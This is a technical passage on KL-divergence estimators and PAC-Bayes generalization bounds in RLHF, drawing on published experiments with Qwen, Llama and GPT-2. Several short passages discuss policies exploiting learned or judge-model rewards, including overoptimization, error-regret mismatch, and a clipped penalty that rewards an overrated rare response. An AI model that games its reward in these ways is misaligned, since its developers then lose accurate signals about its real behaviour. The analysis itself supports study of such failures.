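| $k_2$ | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 0.113 |
| $k_3$ | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.455 |

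Here $k_3$ is slightly noisier than $k_1$, but it is much less noisy when the two models are close. If the policy's probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the true divergence is 0.0050 nats. The standard deviation of $k_1$ is then 0.10, about twenty times the quantity it estimates, while that of $k_3$ is 0.0007.

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions with a variance of 1 and different means. The first two rows below are his tests, and the other two rows come from the same formulas.

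| True KL (nats) | Standard deviation of $k_1$ | Standard deviation of $k_3$ | Average of $k_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| 4.5 | 3.0 | 90 | 14.6 |

Schulman concluded from his tests that $k_3$ appeared to be strictly better than $k_2$. It also had lower variance than $k_1$, the other unbiased estimator. But for these distributions, $k_3$ becomes noisier than $k_1$ when the KL divergence exceeds 0.63 nats, just above the larger of the two values he tested. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the ratio $q$, whose variance under the policy is the chi-squared divergence of the reference model from the policy. This variance can be very large if the policy has almost stopped writing something that the reference model writes often.

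### Summing exactly over the next token

Amini and colleagues reduce the noise with Rao–Blackwellization, a standard statistical technique that replaces part of a random estimate with its exact average. They still sample a response, but at each position they compute the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions instead of the log ratio of the sampled token, and then sum these divergences. The resulting estimate is unbiased and never negative, and its variance is never higher than that of $k_1$.

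In the two-token example, this gives 0.368 whichever token the policy samples. With longer responses, some noise remains because the later divergences depend on the earlier tokens. Suppose the policy writes one more token. After the common token, it agrees with the reference model. After the rare one, it again has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, against the reference model's 0.5 and 0.5. The estimate is then 0.368 nine times out of ten and 0.736 otherwise, which averages to the correct value of 0.405.

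The extra computation is modest because both models already calculate a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reduces it further by computing the sum exactly for only the most likely tokens and sampling from the rest. Simply adding the two parts gives a biased gradient, so the method includes a correction term.

To measure the improvement, Amini and colleagues used DPO to train a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews. They then sampled 4,000 continuations of each of 512 prompts and estimated the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. The table gives the average estimate and its standard deviation.

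| Estimator | 1 sample per prompt | 10 samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| $k_3$ | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Rao–Blackwell | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

With one sample per prompt, the Rao–Blackwell estimator cuts the variance by about half, the same reduction as doubling the number of samples. The standard deviations appear to be for the average over all 512 prompts, so the error for a single response would be several nats.

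$k_3$ did badly because the trained model occasionally wrote a negative review to which the original model gave a far higher probability. Amini and colleagues attribute its low average to numerical instability, but missing rare samples would have the same effect. If a policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 and the reference model gives each 0.5, the true divergence is 0.69 nats. A batch of 100 samples has a 90% chance of not containing the rarer token, in which case $k_3$ gives 0.19 nats.

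Lower variance also helped in training. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with the ordinary gradient estimator and 18 with the Rao–Blackwell version, at various penalty strengths. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, 76% came from Rao–Blackwell training.

### An accurate value can give the wrong gradient

Training changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ using the gradient of the penalty, and a good estimate of the penalty's value does not guarantee a good estimate of its gradient. The parameters affect both the estimator $k$ and the probability of sampling each response, so the product rule gives two terms:

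$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta k\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[k\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Putting the estimator in the loss and differentiating it automatically gives only the first term. GRPO does this with $k_3$. InstructGPT's version of PPO instead treats $k_1$ as a constant and subtracts it from the reward, which gives only the second term.

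For $k_1$, the first term averages to zero because probabilities sum to one, so the second term is the whole gradient. This is why $k_1$ works in the reward but not in the loss.

To see the effect of each choice, suppose the policy in the two-token example gives the common token a probability of $\sigma(\theta) = 0.9$. The true gradient of the KL divergence is then 0.198. The last column summarizes experiments from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025).

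| Estimator and place | Average gradient in the example | Training result |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | 0.198 | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| $k_2$ in the loss | 0.198 | Not tested |
| $k_3$ in the reward | −0.202 | Partial or complete collapse |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 0.400 | Stable |
| $k_3$ in both | 0.198 | Better than $k_3$ in the loss alone |

With $k_3$ in the reward, the gradient has the wrong sign, so the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference model. The rare token's penalty is 2.391, far more than the common token's, even though the policy already produces the rare token less often than the reference model does. Training makes it even rarer, which raises its penalty further. This feedback may explain the collapse, which Shah and colleagues attribute to high bias and variance.

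The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with an automatic answer check as the reward. Five responses per problem were sampled from the current policy, and the penalty coefficients tested were 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With $k_1$ in the loss, Llama was unstable at three of the four coefficients. The term adds noise without restraining the policy, and where training stayed stable, the results resembled those with no penalty. With $k_3$ in the reward, both models collapsed at least partly at every coefficient.

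The two stable single placements also differed in accuracy. At a coefficient of 0.05, Qwen's accuracy on mathematics tests was on average 6% higher, in relative terms, with $k_1$ in the reward than with $k_3$ in the loss, and its accuracy on college physics, chemistry and biology questions was 19% higher. For Llama, the advantage was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions.

Bias may not explain the whole gap, because the same coefficient can penalize the policy more strongly in one placement than in the other. In the example, $k_3$ in the loss pulls the policy back twice as hard as the true gradient does. Lower coefficients gave better results for both placements, so part of the gap could come from a stronger penalty. A fairer comparison would tune the coefficient separately for each placement. On a separate code-reasoning task, the model trained without any penalty did best.

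### The divergence that GRPO reduces

Putting $k_3$ in the loss still restrains the policy, but Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that it minimizes a different divergence. For a single choice, its average gradient is that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, with the two distributions reversed. The optimum of the regularized objective then changes from the exponential formula to

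$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\lambda - r_\phi(x,y)},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the earlier three-response example at $\beta = 1$, the intended optimum has probabilities of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. The reversed penalty gives 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44, so the rare response with the highest proxy reward becomes more than twice as common as intended.

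The reversed divergence is also a worse guide to coverage. Raising a response's probability from one in a billion to 0.01 adds 0.15 nats to the usual divergence but only 0.01 nats to the reversed one, because the reversed average gives almost no weight to responses that the reference model rarely produces.

Liu and colleagues compare the factors by which each method multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability. Putting $k_2$ in the loss gives exactly the correct factor, the log ratio $-\ln q$. Putting $k_3$ in the loss gives $1-q$, which is close to the log ratio only when $q$ is near 1. If the policy has made a response 100 times more likely, the correct factor is 4.6 and the $k_3$ factor is 0.99. If the policy has made it 100 times less likely, the factors are −4.6 and −99.

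In their tests with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training with $k_1$ in the loss was almost indistinguishable from training without a penalty. Training was steadier with $k_2$ than with $k_3$, and the policy stayed closer to the reference model, as measured by the difference in log-probabilities. Shah and colleagues, however, found that $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ stayed lower with $k_3$ in the loss than with $k_1$ in the reward. These findings are compatible if each method best controls the divergence it actually minimizes.

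The difference matters most when the policy is far from the reference model. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a weak penalty, and the correct gradient and $k_3$ in the loss gave similar rewards at a given KL. They suggest that the two directions of KL were nearly equal because the policy had moved so little. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL divergence alone. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while using $k_3$ in the loss reduced it only a little.

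### Penalties on tokens and on whole responses

Even a correct gradient at each token can omit part of the gradient for the whole response. Tang and Munos point out that an early token changes which later tokens the policy samples, and therefore the later divergences. A loss that adds up separate penalties for each token omits this effect.

In the two-token example with a second position, a separate penalty at each position gives a gradient of 0.198 for the first token's parameter. The true gradient is 0.165, because making the common token more likely also makes the branch where the models disagree again less likely. Subtracting the total of $k_1$ over the response from the reward accounts for this, since each token's gradient then depends on the total. In Tang and Munos's imitation test, gradients for the whole response reduced the divergence faster than token-level ones.

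Liu and colleagues treat the whole response as a single action and prove that $k_2$ in the loss then matches $k_1$ in the reward. Applying $k_2$ to each token separately omits that token's effect on later tokens.

Applying $k_3$ to a whole response creates a different problem, because the ratio $q$ is then a product over all the tokens and can become very large. If a response's log-probability is 20 nats lower under the policy than under the reference model, $q$ is about 485 million. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses $k_2$ for this reason. In its tests on Sudoku, the choice of estimator was crucial for stable learning.

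### Rollouts from an older policy

These results assume that the samples come from the current policy. In large training runs, an older copy of the policy often generates responses while the trainer updates the latest one, which saves time but makes the samples stale.

Suppose the current policy still has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but the older copy that generated the tokens had 0.6 and 0.4. Without a correction, $k_1$ averages −0.291 and $k_3$ averages 1.042, although the true divergence is 0.368. The PyTorch documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that $k_3$ estimates neither direction of KL when the tokens come from another source.

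Importance weights can correct this, as they do for a recommender's log. The current policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old copy to write the common token and a quarter as likely to write the rare one. With these ratios as weights, both $k_1$ and $k_3$ again average 0.368. The reference model appears in the estimator but not in the weights.

For a whole response, the weight is a product over its tokens, so it has the same variance problem as reward-model reweighting. With 1,000 uncorrelated tokens, a typical change of only 10% in each token's probability cuts the effective number of samples by a factor of about 22,000.

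Trainers therefore usually weight each token separately or omit the weights. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) notes that per-token weights leave the gradient biased, as in PPO, and that a few tokens unlikely under the old policy can still dominate the gradient. According to Shah and colleagues, trainers commonly use per-token weights when the penalty is in the reward and no weights when it is in the loss. With stale rollouts, none of the four single placements they compared gives an unbiased gradient for the whole response.

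A biased penalty can still be useful. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, with rollouts at three levels of staleness. Training was unstable without a penalty. A penalty coefficient of only 0.005 stabilized it when $k_1$ was in the reward or $k_3$ was in the loss, but not with the other two combinations. In a similar test on mathematics, $k_1$ in the reward again gave the better final model.

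*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps $k_3$ but multiplies it by the ratio of the current policy's token probability to the old policy's, and differentiates the product. The derivative of the ratio adds the missing term, so each token's gradient is multiplied by the correct log ratio and the importance weight. This corrects the gradient at each token but not the effect of early tokens on later ones. According to the paper, the uncorrected $k_3$ is especially inaccurate for tokens that are much less probable under the policy than under the reference model.

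*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of $k_3$ with the gradient of $k_2$. This combination is unbiased for fresh samples. According to the paper's analysis, the gradients of $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ are all biased for stale samples, though $k_2$'s is usually the least biased.

Even fresh rollouts can be slightly off-policy, because many systems generate text with one program and train with another, and the two can compute different probabilities from the same weights. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), on training the Ring-1T reasoning model, reports that this mismatch can grow during training, especially in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The paper's remedy, IcePop, discards the updates from tokens on which the two probabilities differ too much.

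### Which systems keep the penalty

Systems trained with the same algorithm can differ in whether they keep the KL penalty. *GLM-5* (2026) uses a version of IcePop to train on mathematics, science, code and tool use, but removes the penalty to speed up improvement. *SciLENS* (2026), a system for finding and combining scientific evidence, also uses IcePop but keeps the penalty to prevent catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before training.

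Lambert gives other examples in *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture from his course on post-training. The Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. For TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, Lambert and his colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set it to zero. The training library open-instruct still has a fixed penalty coefficient of 0.05. Liu and colleagues add that DAPO, a method for training reasoning models, dropped the penalty, while ProRL kept it, using $k_2$ in the loss, and periodically reset the reference model.

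When an automatic checker supplies the reward, the main reason for a penalty in RLHF largely disappears. Lambert says that such rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. The penalty can also hold back success on hard problems. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the reference model succeeds with probability $c$, the KL-regularized optimum succeeds with probability

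$$\frac{c\,e^{1/\beta}}{c\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - c}.$$

If the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the optimal policy under the KL penalty solves it 2% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.8% of the time at $\beta = 0.05$. Without a penalty, the optimal policy always solves it, though training may not reach that policy. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a penalty whose optimal policy always answers correctly and preserves the reference model's relative probabilities among correct responses.

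Developers may remove the KL penalty even without an exact checker for every reward. GLM-5's developers removed it although the model's rewards are pass-or-fail verdicts that come partly from judge models, which a policy might learn to exploit.

Preventing forgetting is a reason to keep a penalty even when the reward is exact. *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, which Lambert describes, found that the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96. They averaged under the original model, and $k_3$ in the loss reduces the KL in this direction for a single choice. Its gradient is wrong for the RLHF objective but might therefore help prevent forgetting, although Shah and colleagues' results on science questions favoured $k_1$ in the reward. *RL's Razor* also found that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends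 to keep the model close to the original without a penalty, which may be why some systems work without one.

Stability is another reason, but developers increasingly pursue it by limiting drift from the rollout policy. Lambert reports that this drift has become a bigger problem than drift from the starting model when training agents to use tools over many turns. TMax's instabilities increased after 10 turns and were absent below five. In addition to using a KL penalty, DeepSeek-V3.2 ignores low-scoring responses when the current policy has moved too far from the one that generated them. The rollout policy serves as a logging policy here, and correcting for drift from it doesn't require a reference model.

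## A 2026 PAC-Bayes bound for RLHF with a shifted reward model

A guarantee for a recommender relies on a log of true rewards, but RLHF has only a reward model's predictions. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) is the most direct attempt at a guarantee for this case. It uses PAC-Bayes tools to account for sampling noise, as London and Sandler did, and adds separate terms for the reward model's errors and for an approximation in the KL penalty.

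### Three sources of error

A developer draws $n$ prompts, generates $K$ responses to each from the policy $\pi_\theta$, and averages the penalized scores:

$$\hat J(\theta) = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Big[\hat r(x_i,y_{ij}) - \beta\,\ell^{\tau}_\theta(x_i,y_{ij})\Big], \qquad \ell_\theta(x,y) = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward model and $\ell_\theta$ is the log ratio for a whole response, which Lambert computes by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens under each model and subtracting. The superscript means the developer clips the log ratio, so values above a threshold $\tau$ become $\tau$ and values below $-\tau$ become $-\tau$. A 200-token response has a log ratio of 20 if its tokens' log ratios average 0.1. PPO clips a different ratio, the one between the current policy and the rollout policy.

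The developer would like to know $J^\star(\theta)$, the same average over all prompts and responses, with the true reward $r^\star$ and no clipping. Both rewards must lie between 0 and 1. Tang and colleagues insert two intermediate objectives, $J^\tau_{\hat r}$ and $J_{\hat r}$. Both use the learned reward and unlimited samples, but only the first clips the log ratio. The triangle inequality then gives

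$$\big|\hat J - J^\star\big| \;\le\; \underbrace{\big|\hat J - J^{\tau}_{\hat r}\big|}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{\big|J_{\hat r} - J^\star\big|}_{\text{reward shift}} + \underbrace{\big|J^{\tau}_{\hat r} - J_{\hat r}\big|}_{\text{KL clipping}}.$$

For the sampling error, each term in the average lies in an interval of length $1+2\beta\tau$, because the reward contributes at most 1 and the clipped penalty ranges from $-\beta\tau$ to $\beta\tau$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of bounded, independent quantities strays from its expected value. Applying it once to the prompts and once to the responses gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

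$$\big|\hat J - J^{\tau}_{\hat r}\big| \;\le\; (1+2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2nK}}\right).$$

More responses per prompt shrink only the second square root.

In the reward shift error the two penalties cancel, which leaves the average of $\hat r - r^\star$ over the new policy's responses. Let $D_{\mathrm{train}}$ be the distribution of prompts and responses in the reward model's training data, $D_\theta$ the distribution that the new policy produces, and $\varepsilon$ the reward model's root-mean-square error under $D_{\mathrm{train}}$. As in offline preference training, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

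$$\big|J_{\hat r} - J^\star\big| \;\le\; \mathcal C(\theta)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \mathcal C(\theta) = \sqrt{\mathbb E_{D_{\mathrm{train}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{D_\theta}{D_{\mathrm{train}}}\right)^{2}\right]}.$$

This is the square root of the earlier coverage coefficient, extended to include prompts. It is at most the product of a factor for the change in prompts and a factor for the change in responses. If half of a chatbot's users ask about code but only a tenth of the labelled prompts were about code, the prompt factor is 1.67. The response factor uses the worst prompt instead of an average over prompts, so one badly covered prompt can make it very large.

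The clipping error is at most $\beta$ times the amount by which $|\ell_\theta|$ exceeds $\tau$, averaged over the new policy's responses.

### Where the PAC-Bayes term appears

The bounds so far apply to a policy that the developer fixed before drawing the evaluation prompts. For a policy chosen using those prompts, Tang and colleagues take a prior $\mathbb P$ over policy parameters, fixed in advance, and a distribution $\mathbb Q$ chosen afterwards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $\mathbb Q$ satisfies

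$$\begin{aligned}
\big|\hat J(\mathbb Q) - J^\star(\mathbb Q)\big| \;\le\;& (1+2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mathbb Q\|\mathbb P)+\ln(8/\delta)}{2n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mathbb Q\|\mathbb P)+\ln(8/\delta)}{2nK}}\right)\\
&+ \mathbb E_{\theta\sim\mathbb Q}[\mathcal C(\theta)]\;\varepsilon \;+\; \beta\,\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\mathbb Q}\,\mathbb E_{D_\theta}\big[\max(|\ell_\theta|-\tau,\,0)\big].
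\end{aligned}$$

The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\mathbb Q\|\mathbb P)$ appears only in the first line. Staying near the prior makes the estimate from a finite sample more trustworthy, but it does not reduce the reward shift term.

Suppose a developer uses 10,000 prompts with four responses each, $\beta = 0.05$, $\tau = 20$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The factor $1+2\beta\tau$ is 3. At a divergence of 100 nats, the two square roots are 0.072 and 0.036, so the sampling error is at most 0.33. If the coverage coefficient is 10 and the reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.1, the reward shift term is 1.0, which is the whole range of the reward, so the bound is uninformative.

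| KL from prior (nats) | Prompts | Sampling error | Reward shift error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.07 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.01 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 1.0 |

A coverage coefficient of 10 is not extreme. It corresponds to an average squared weight of 100, and the average squared weight is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, so any policy more than 4.6 nats from the reward model's training distribution has a coefficient above 10. The post *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* calls the underlying problem "error-regret mismatch", in which a reward model is accurate on its training distribution but the policy optimized against it is still poor.

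The developer can also avoid the divergence term by evaluating on fresh prompts. The fixed-policy version of the bound then applies, and the sampling error is 0.07 however far training moved the policy. Choosing the best of 20 checkpoints on those prompts adds only $\ln 20 = 3.0$ nats, which raises the sampling error to 0.09.

A divergence as low as 100 nats would be hard to achieve for a fully trained model. Tang and colleagues also derive a formula for stochastic gradient descent that treats the final weights as Gaussian around an optimum. If the standard deviation of this Gaussian is a tenth of the prior's in every direction, each weight adds at least 1.8 nats to the divergence, which comes to at least 1.8 billion nats for a model with a billion weights.

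The printed proof has a fixable gap. It treats the sampled responses as a single dataset shared by all policies, but each policy generates its own responses. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) handle the same problem in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* by fixing the randomness in advance. They add Gumbel noise to the score of every possible next token and pick the token with the highest total, which is equivalent to ordinary sampling. Each response is then a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the policy, and the noise is the same for all policies.

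### One symbol for two distributions

Tang and colleagues write $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for both the model in the KL penalty and the mixture of policies that produced the comparisons. In practice, the penalty uses a single fixed model, but this notation, taken literally, would require a trainer to compute the penalty against the whole mixture, including any human writers. The proof still holds if we write $\mu$ for the mixture and keep $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the fixed model, because the fixed model appears only in the sampling and clipping terms and the mixture appears only in the reward shift term.

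For example, suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one in prose and one as a bullet list. The anchor, an SFT model, writes each half the time. The models that produced the comparisons wrote the list once in 10,000 answers. The reward model scores the prose answer correctly but overrates the list by 1, so its root-mean-square error on the comparison data is $\sqrt{0.0001} = 0.01$.

| Policy | KL from anchor (nats) | Coverage coefficient under μ | Reward shift bound | Actual reward error |
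|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the anchor | 0 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always prose | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0 |

The first policy has not moved from the anchor, yet the reward model overestimates its average reward by 0.5. The second has moved away from the anchor but is safer. If we assumed the comparisons came from the anchor, we would calculate a coefficient of 1 for the first policy and a reward shift error of at most 0.01, which is 50 times too small.

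The PAC-Bayes prior does not remove the error either. If $\mathbb P$ puts all its weight on the SFT model and $\mathbb Q$ equals $\mathbb P$, their divergence is zero but the error is still 0.5. A small KL divergence from the anchor would not ensure coverage even if the anchor had generated every response, because the chi-squared divergence could still be large.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, does separate $\mu$ from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For users with differing preferences, they measure distortion, the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy that RLHF produces. Earlier work found that distortion can grow exponentially with the temperature parameter of the Bradley–Terry model. Oko and colleagues trace this growth to the mismatch between $\mu$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. They prove that for a version of RLHF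 that clips rewards, in one representative range of penalty strengths, distortion grows roughly in proportion to the temperature parameter times a bound on the log ratio between the two distributions. Without a mismatch, RLHF achieves the best possible distortion up to a constant factor.

### Choosing the clipping threshold

Clipping keeps a few extreme log ratios from dominating the average, but it also changes the quantity that the developer measures. Let $\alpha$ be the sum of the two square roots in the fixed-policy bound. Raising $\tau$ by a small amount increases the sampling error by $2\beta\alpha$ per unit and reduces the clipping error by $\beta$ times the share of responses beyond the threshold. The two effects balance when

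$$\Pr\big(|\ell_\theta| > \tau\big) = 2\alpha.$$

With 10,000 prompts and four responses each, $\alpha$ is 0.022, so the developer should clip the most extreme 4.4% of responses, a share of $2\alpha$. More evaluation data lowers this share and raises the threshold. With fewer than 20 prompts, $2\alpha$ exceeds 1 and the rule sets the threshold to zero, which removes the penalty from the measurement.

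The next table assumes normally distributed log ratios, as in the earlier discussion of importance weights. Their variance under the new policy is then twice the KL divergence from the anchor.

| KL from anchor (nats) | Threshold | Share clipped | Sampling error | Clipping error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | almost none | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 10.4 (rule) | 4.4% | 0.045 | 0.003 | 0.048 |
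| 18 | 20 | 37% | 0.067 | 0.076 | 0.143 |
| 18 | 28.2 (rule) | 4.4% | 0.085 | 0.005 | 0.090 |

A fixed threshold of 20 is too loose for the first policy and too tight for the second. But the rule improves the total by at most about 0.05 here, which is small compared with a reward shift term of 1.0.

For a fixed threshold $\tau$, the clipping error does not shrink as the developer collects more data. The rule also requires the true distribution of log ratios. A developer can estimate $\tau$ from the evaluation sample, but the theorems treat it as fixed, so Tang and colleagues call this a heuristic unless a separate sample or a further argument supports it.

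Using the clipped penalty for training carries a larger risk. At $\beta = 0.05$ and a threshold of 10.4, the penalty on any response is at most 0.52. Suppose the anchor's average reward is 0.40, and the reward model gives a score of 1 to a response that the anchor generates with probability $10^{-60}$. A policy that always generates this response scores 0.48 on the clipped objective, above the anchor's 0.40. With the exact penalty it would score −5.9. Clipping removes most of the penalty on responses that are very unlikely under the anchor. The rule does not account for this because it takes the policy as given.

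A developer who only wants to know the average reward doesn't need to measure the penalty. Setting $\beta = 0$ in the same argument removes the clipping error and, in the running example, reduces the sampling error from 0.33 to 0.11.

### A stability analysis for linear rewards

A month earlier, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) had used algorithmic stability instead, in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. An algorithm is stable if replacing one training prompt barely changes how well the resulting policy does on any prompt. Such an algorithm cannot fit the peculiarities of its training sample too closely, so the policy's performance on that sample is a good guide to its performance on new prompts.

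Li and colleagues assume that the true reward is a linear function of known features and that the trainer can observe it, so their analysis has no reward shift term. It uses the exact KL divergence and so has no clipping error. Their main condition, feature coverage, is that the features of any prompt and response lie almost entirely in the space spanned by the variation in features on the training prompts. The part outside that space must shrink at least as fast as $1/n$.

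Under these assumptions, the shortfall from the best policy shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. This is a stronger kind of result than the PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the error in measuring a policy's value but does not show that training finds a good policy. The guarantee for stochastic gradient ascent has an extra term that shrinks only as $T^{-1/8}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. To match the $1/\sqrt n$ rate, training would need about $n^4$ steps, or $10^{16}$ for 10,000 prompts. The experiments are simulations, and those that test the $1/\sqrt n$ rate use 24 and 32 dimensions.

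Li and colleagues prove that if the features vary in every direction, the trained parameters exactly equal the true ones given enough prompts. This result depends heavily on the assumption that rewards are observed, because a reward model trained on finitely many noisy comparisons could not give it. The feature coverage condition is on the training prompts and the features, not on which policies generated the compared responses.

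### What a developer could compute

| Quantity | What the developer can obtain |
|---|---|
| Sampling error | An exact bound from the sample sizes, the settings and the divergence from the prior |
| Clipping error | An estimate from the log ratios of sampled responses |
| Coverage coefficient | Usually nothing reliable for text |
| Reward model's root-mean-square error | Nothing from comparisons alone |

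The sampling bound can help in choosing how many responses to generate per prompt. If every response takes the same compute, one per prompt is best. In the running example, spreading the 40,000 responses over 40,000 prompts lowers the sampling error from 0.33 to 0.22. If processing a new prompt takes eight times as much compute as generating a response, the best number is $8^{2/3} = 4$ responses per prompt. Tang and colleagues give no such formula for the number of preference labels, which affects the reward shift term.

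As with OpenAI's summaries, the probabilities under the mixture $\mu$ may be unknown. Even if they are known, a sample average would give a misleading estimate of the coverage coefficient. For a policy 18 nats from $\mu$ with normally distributed log ratios, the coefficient is $e^{18}$, or about 66 million. Most of this value comes from responses whose log ratios are around six standard deviations above the policy's average, and only about one in a billion of the policy's responses is that extreme. A sample of 40,000 responses would almost certainly include none of them, so the estimate would be much too small.

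The root-mean-square error compares $\hat r$ with the true reward, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge that preference labels typically do not reveal. More labels would not solve this, because comparisons depend only on differences between scores. If a reward model overrates every response to a prompt by 0.3, this does no harm when comparing or training policies, but the bound includes it as error.

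A developer who could observe the true reward of the new policy's responses would need neither quantity. With one rated response to each of 10,000 prompts, Hoeffding's inequality would give the average reward to within 0.014 with 95% confidence. Zhu and colleagues had such rewards because software can check the answers to their tasks. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, and obtained PAC-Bayes lower bounds on its accuracy that were 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured values. The bounds exceeded the original model's accuracy by 9 to 51 points, so they certified an improvement.

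Their prior favours changes to the original model that have a short description. To keep the description short, they trained a teacher model with a standard adapter, which is a small set of added weights. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher with a far smaller adapter, and rounded each of that adapter's parameters to one of five values. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. In mathematics, with 456,285 prompts, the penalty for the finite number of prompts was 7 to 8 points, which implies a description of roughly a kilobyte, or a divergence of about 5,000 nats. With 10,000 prompts and the settings of the running example, the same divergence would give a sampling error above 2.

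The original model is the starting point for these descriptions, so it serves as a prior, but it produced no logged data. The teacher's training used no KL penalty toward it. The guarantee comes from the short description and from checked rewards on the new model's own responses. It applies only while users' prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. Zhu and colleagues need a new set of problems with checkable answers to cover a new kind of prompt.
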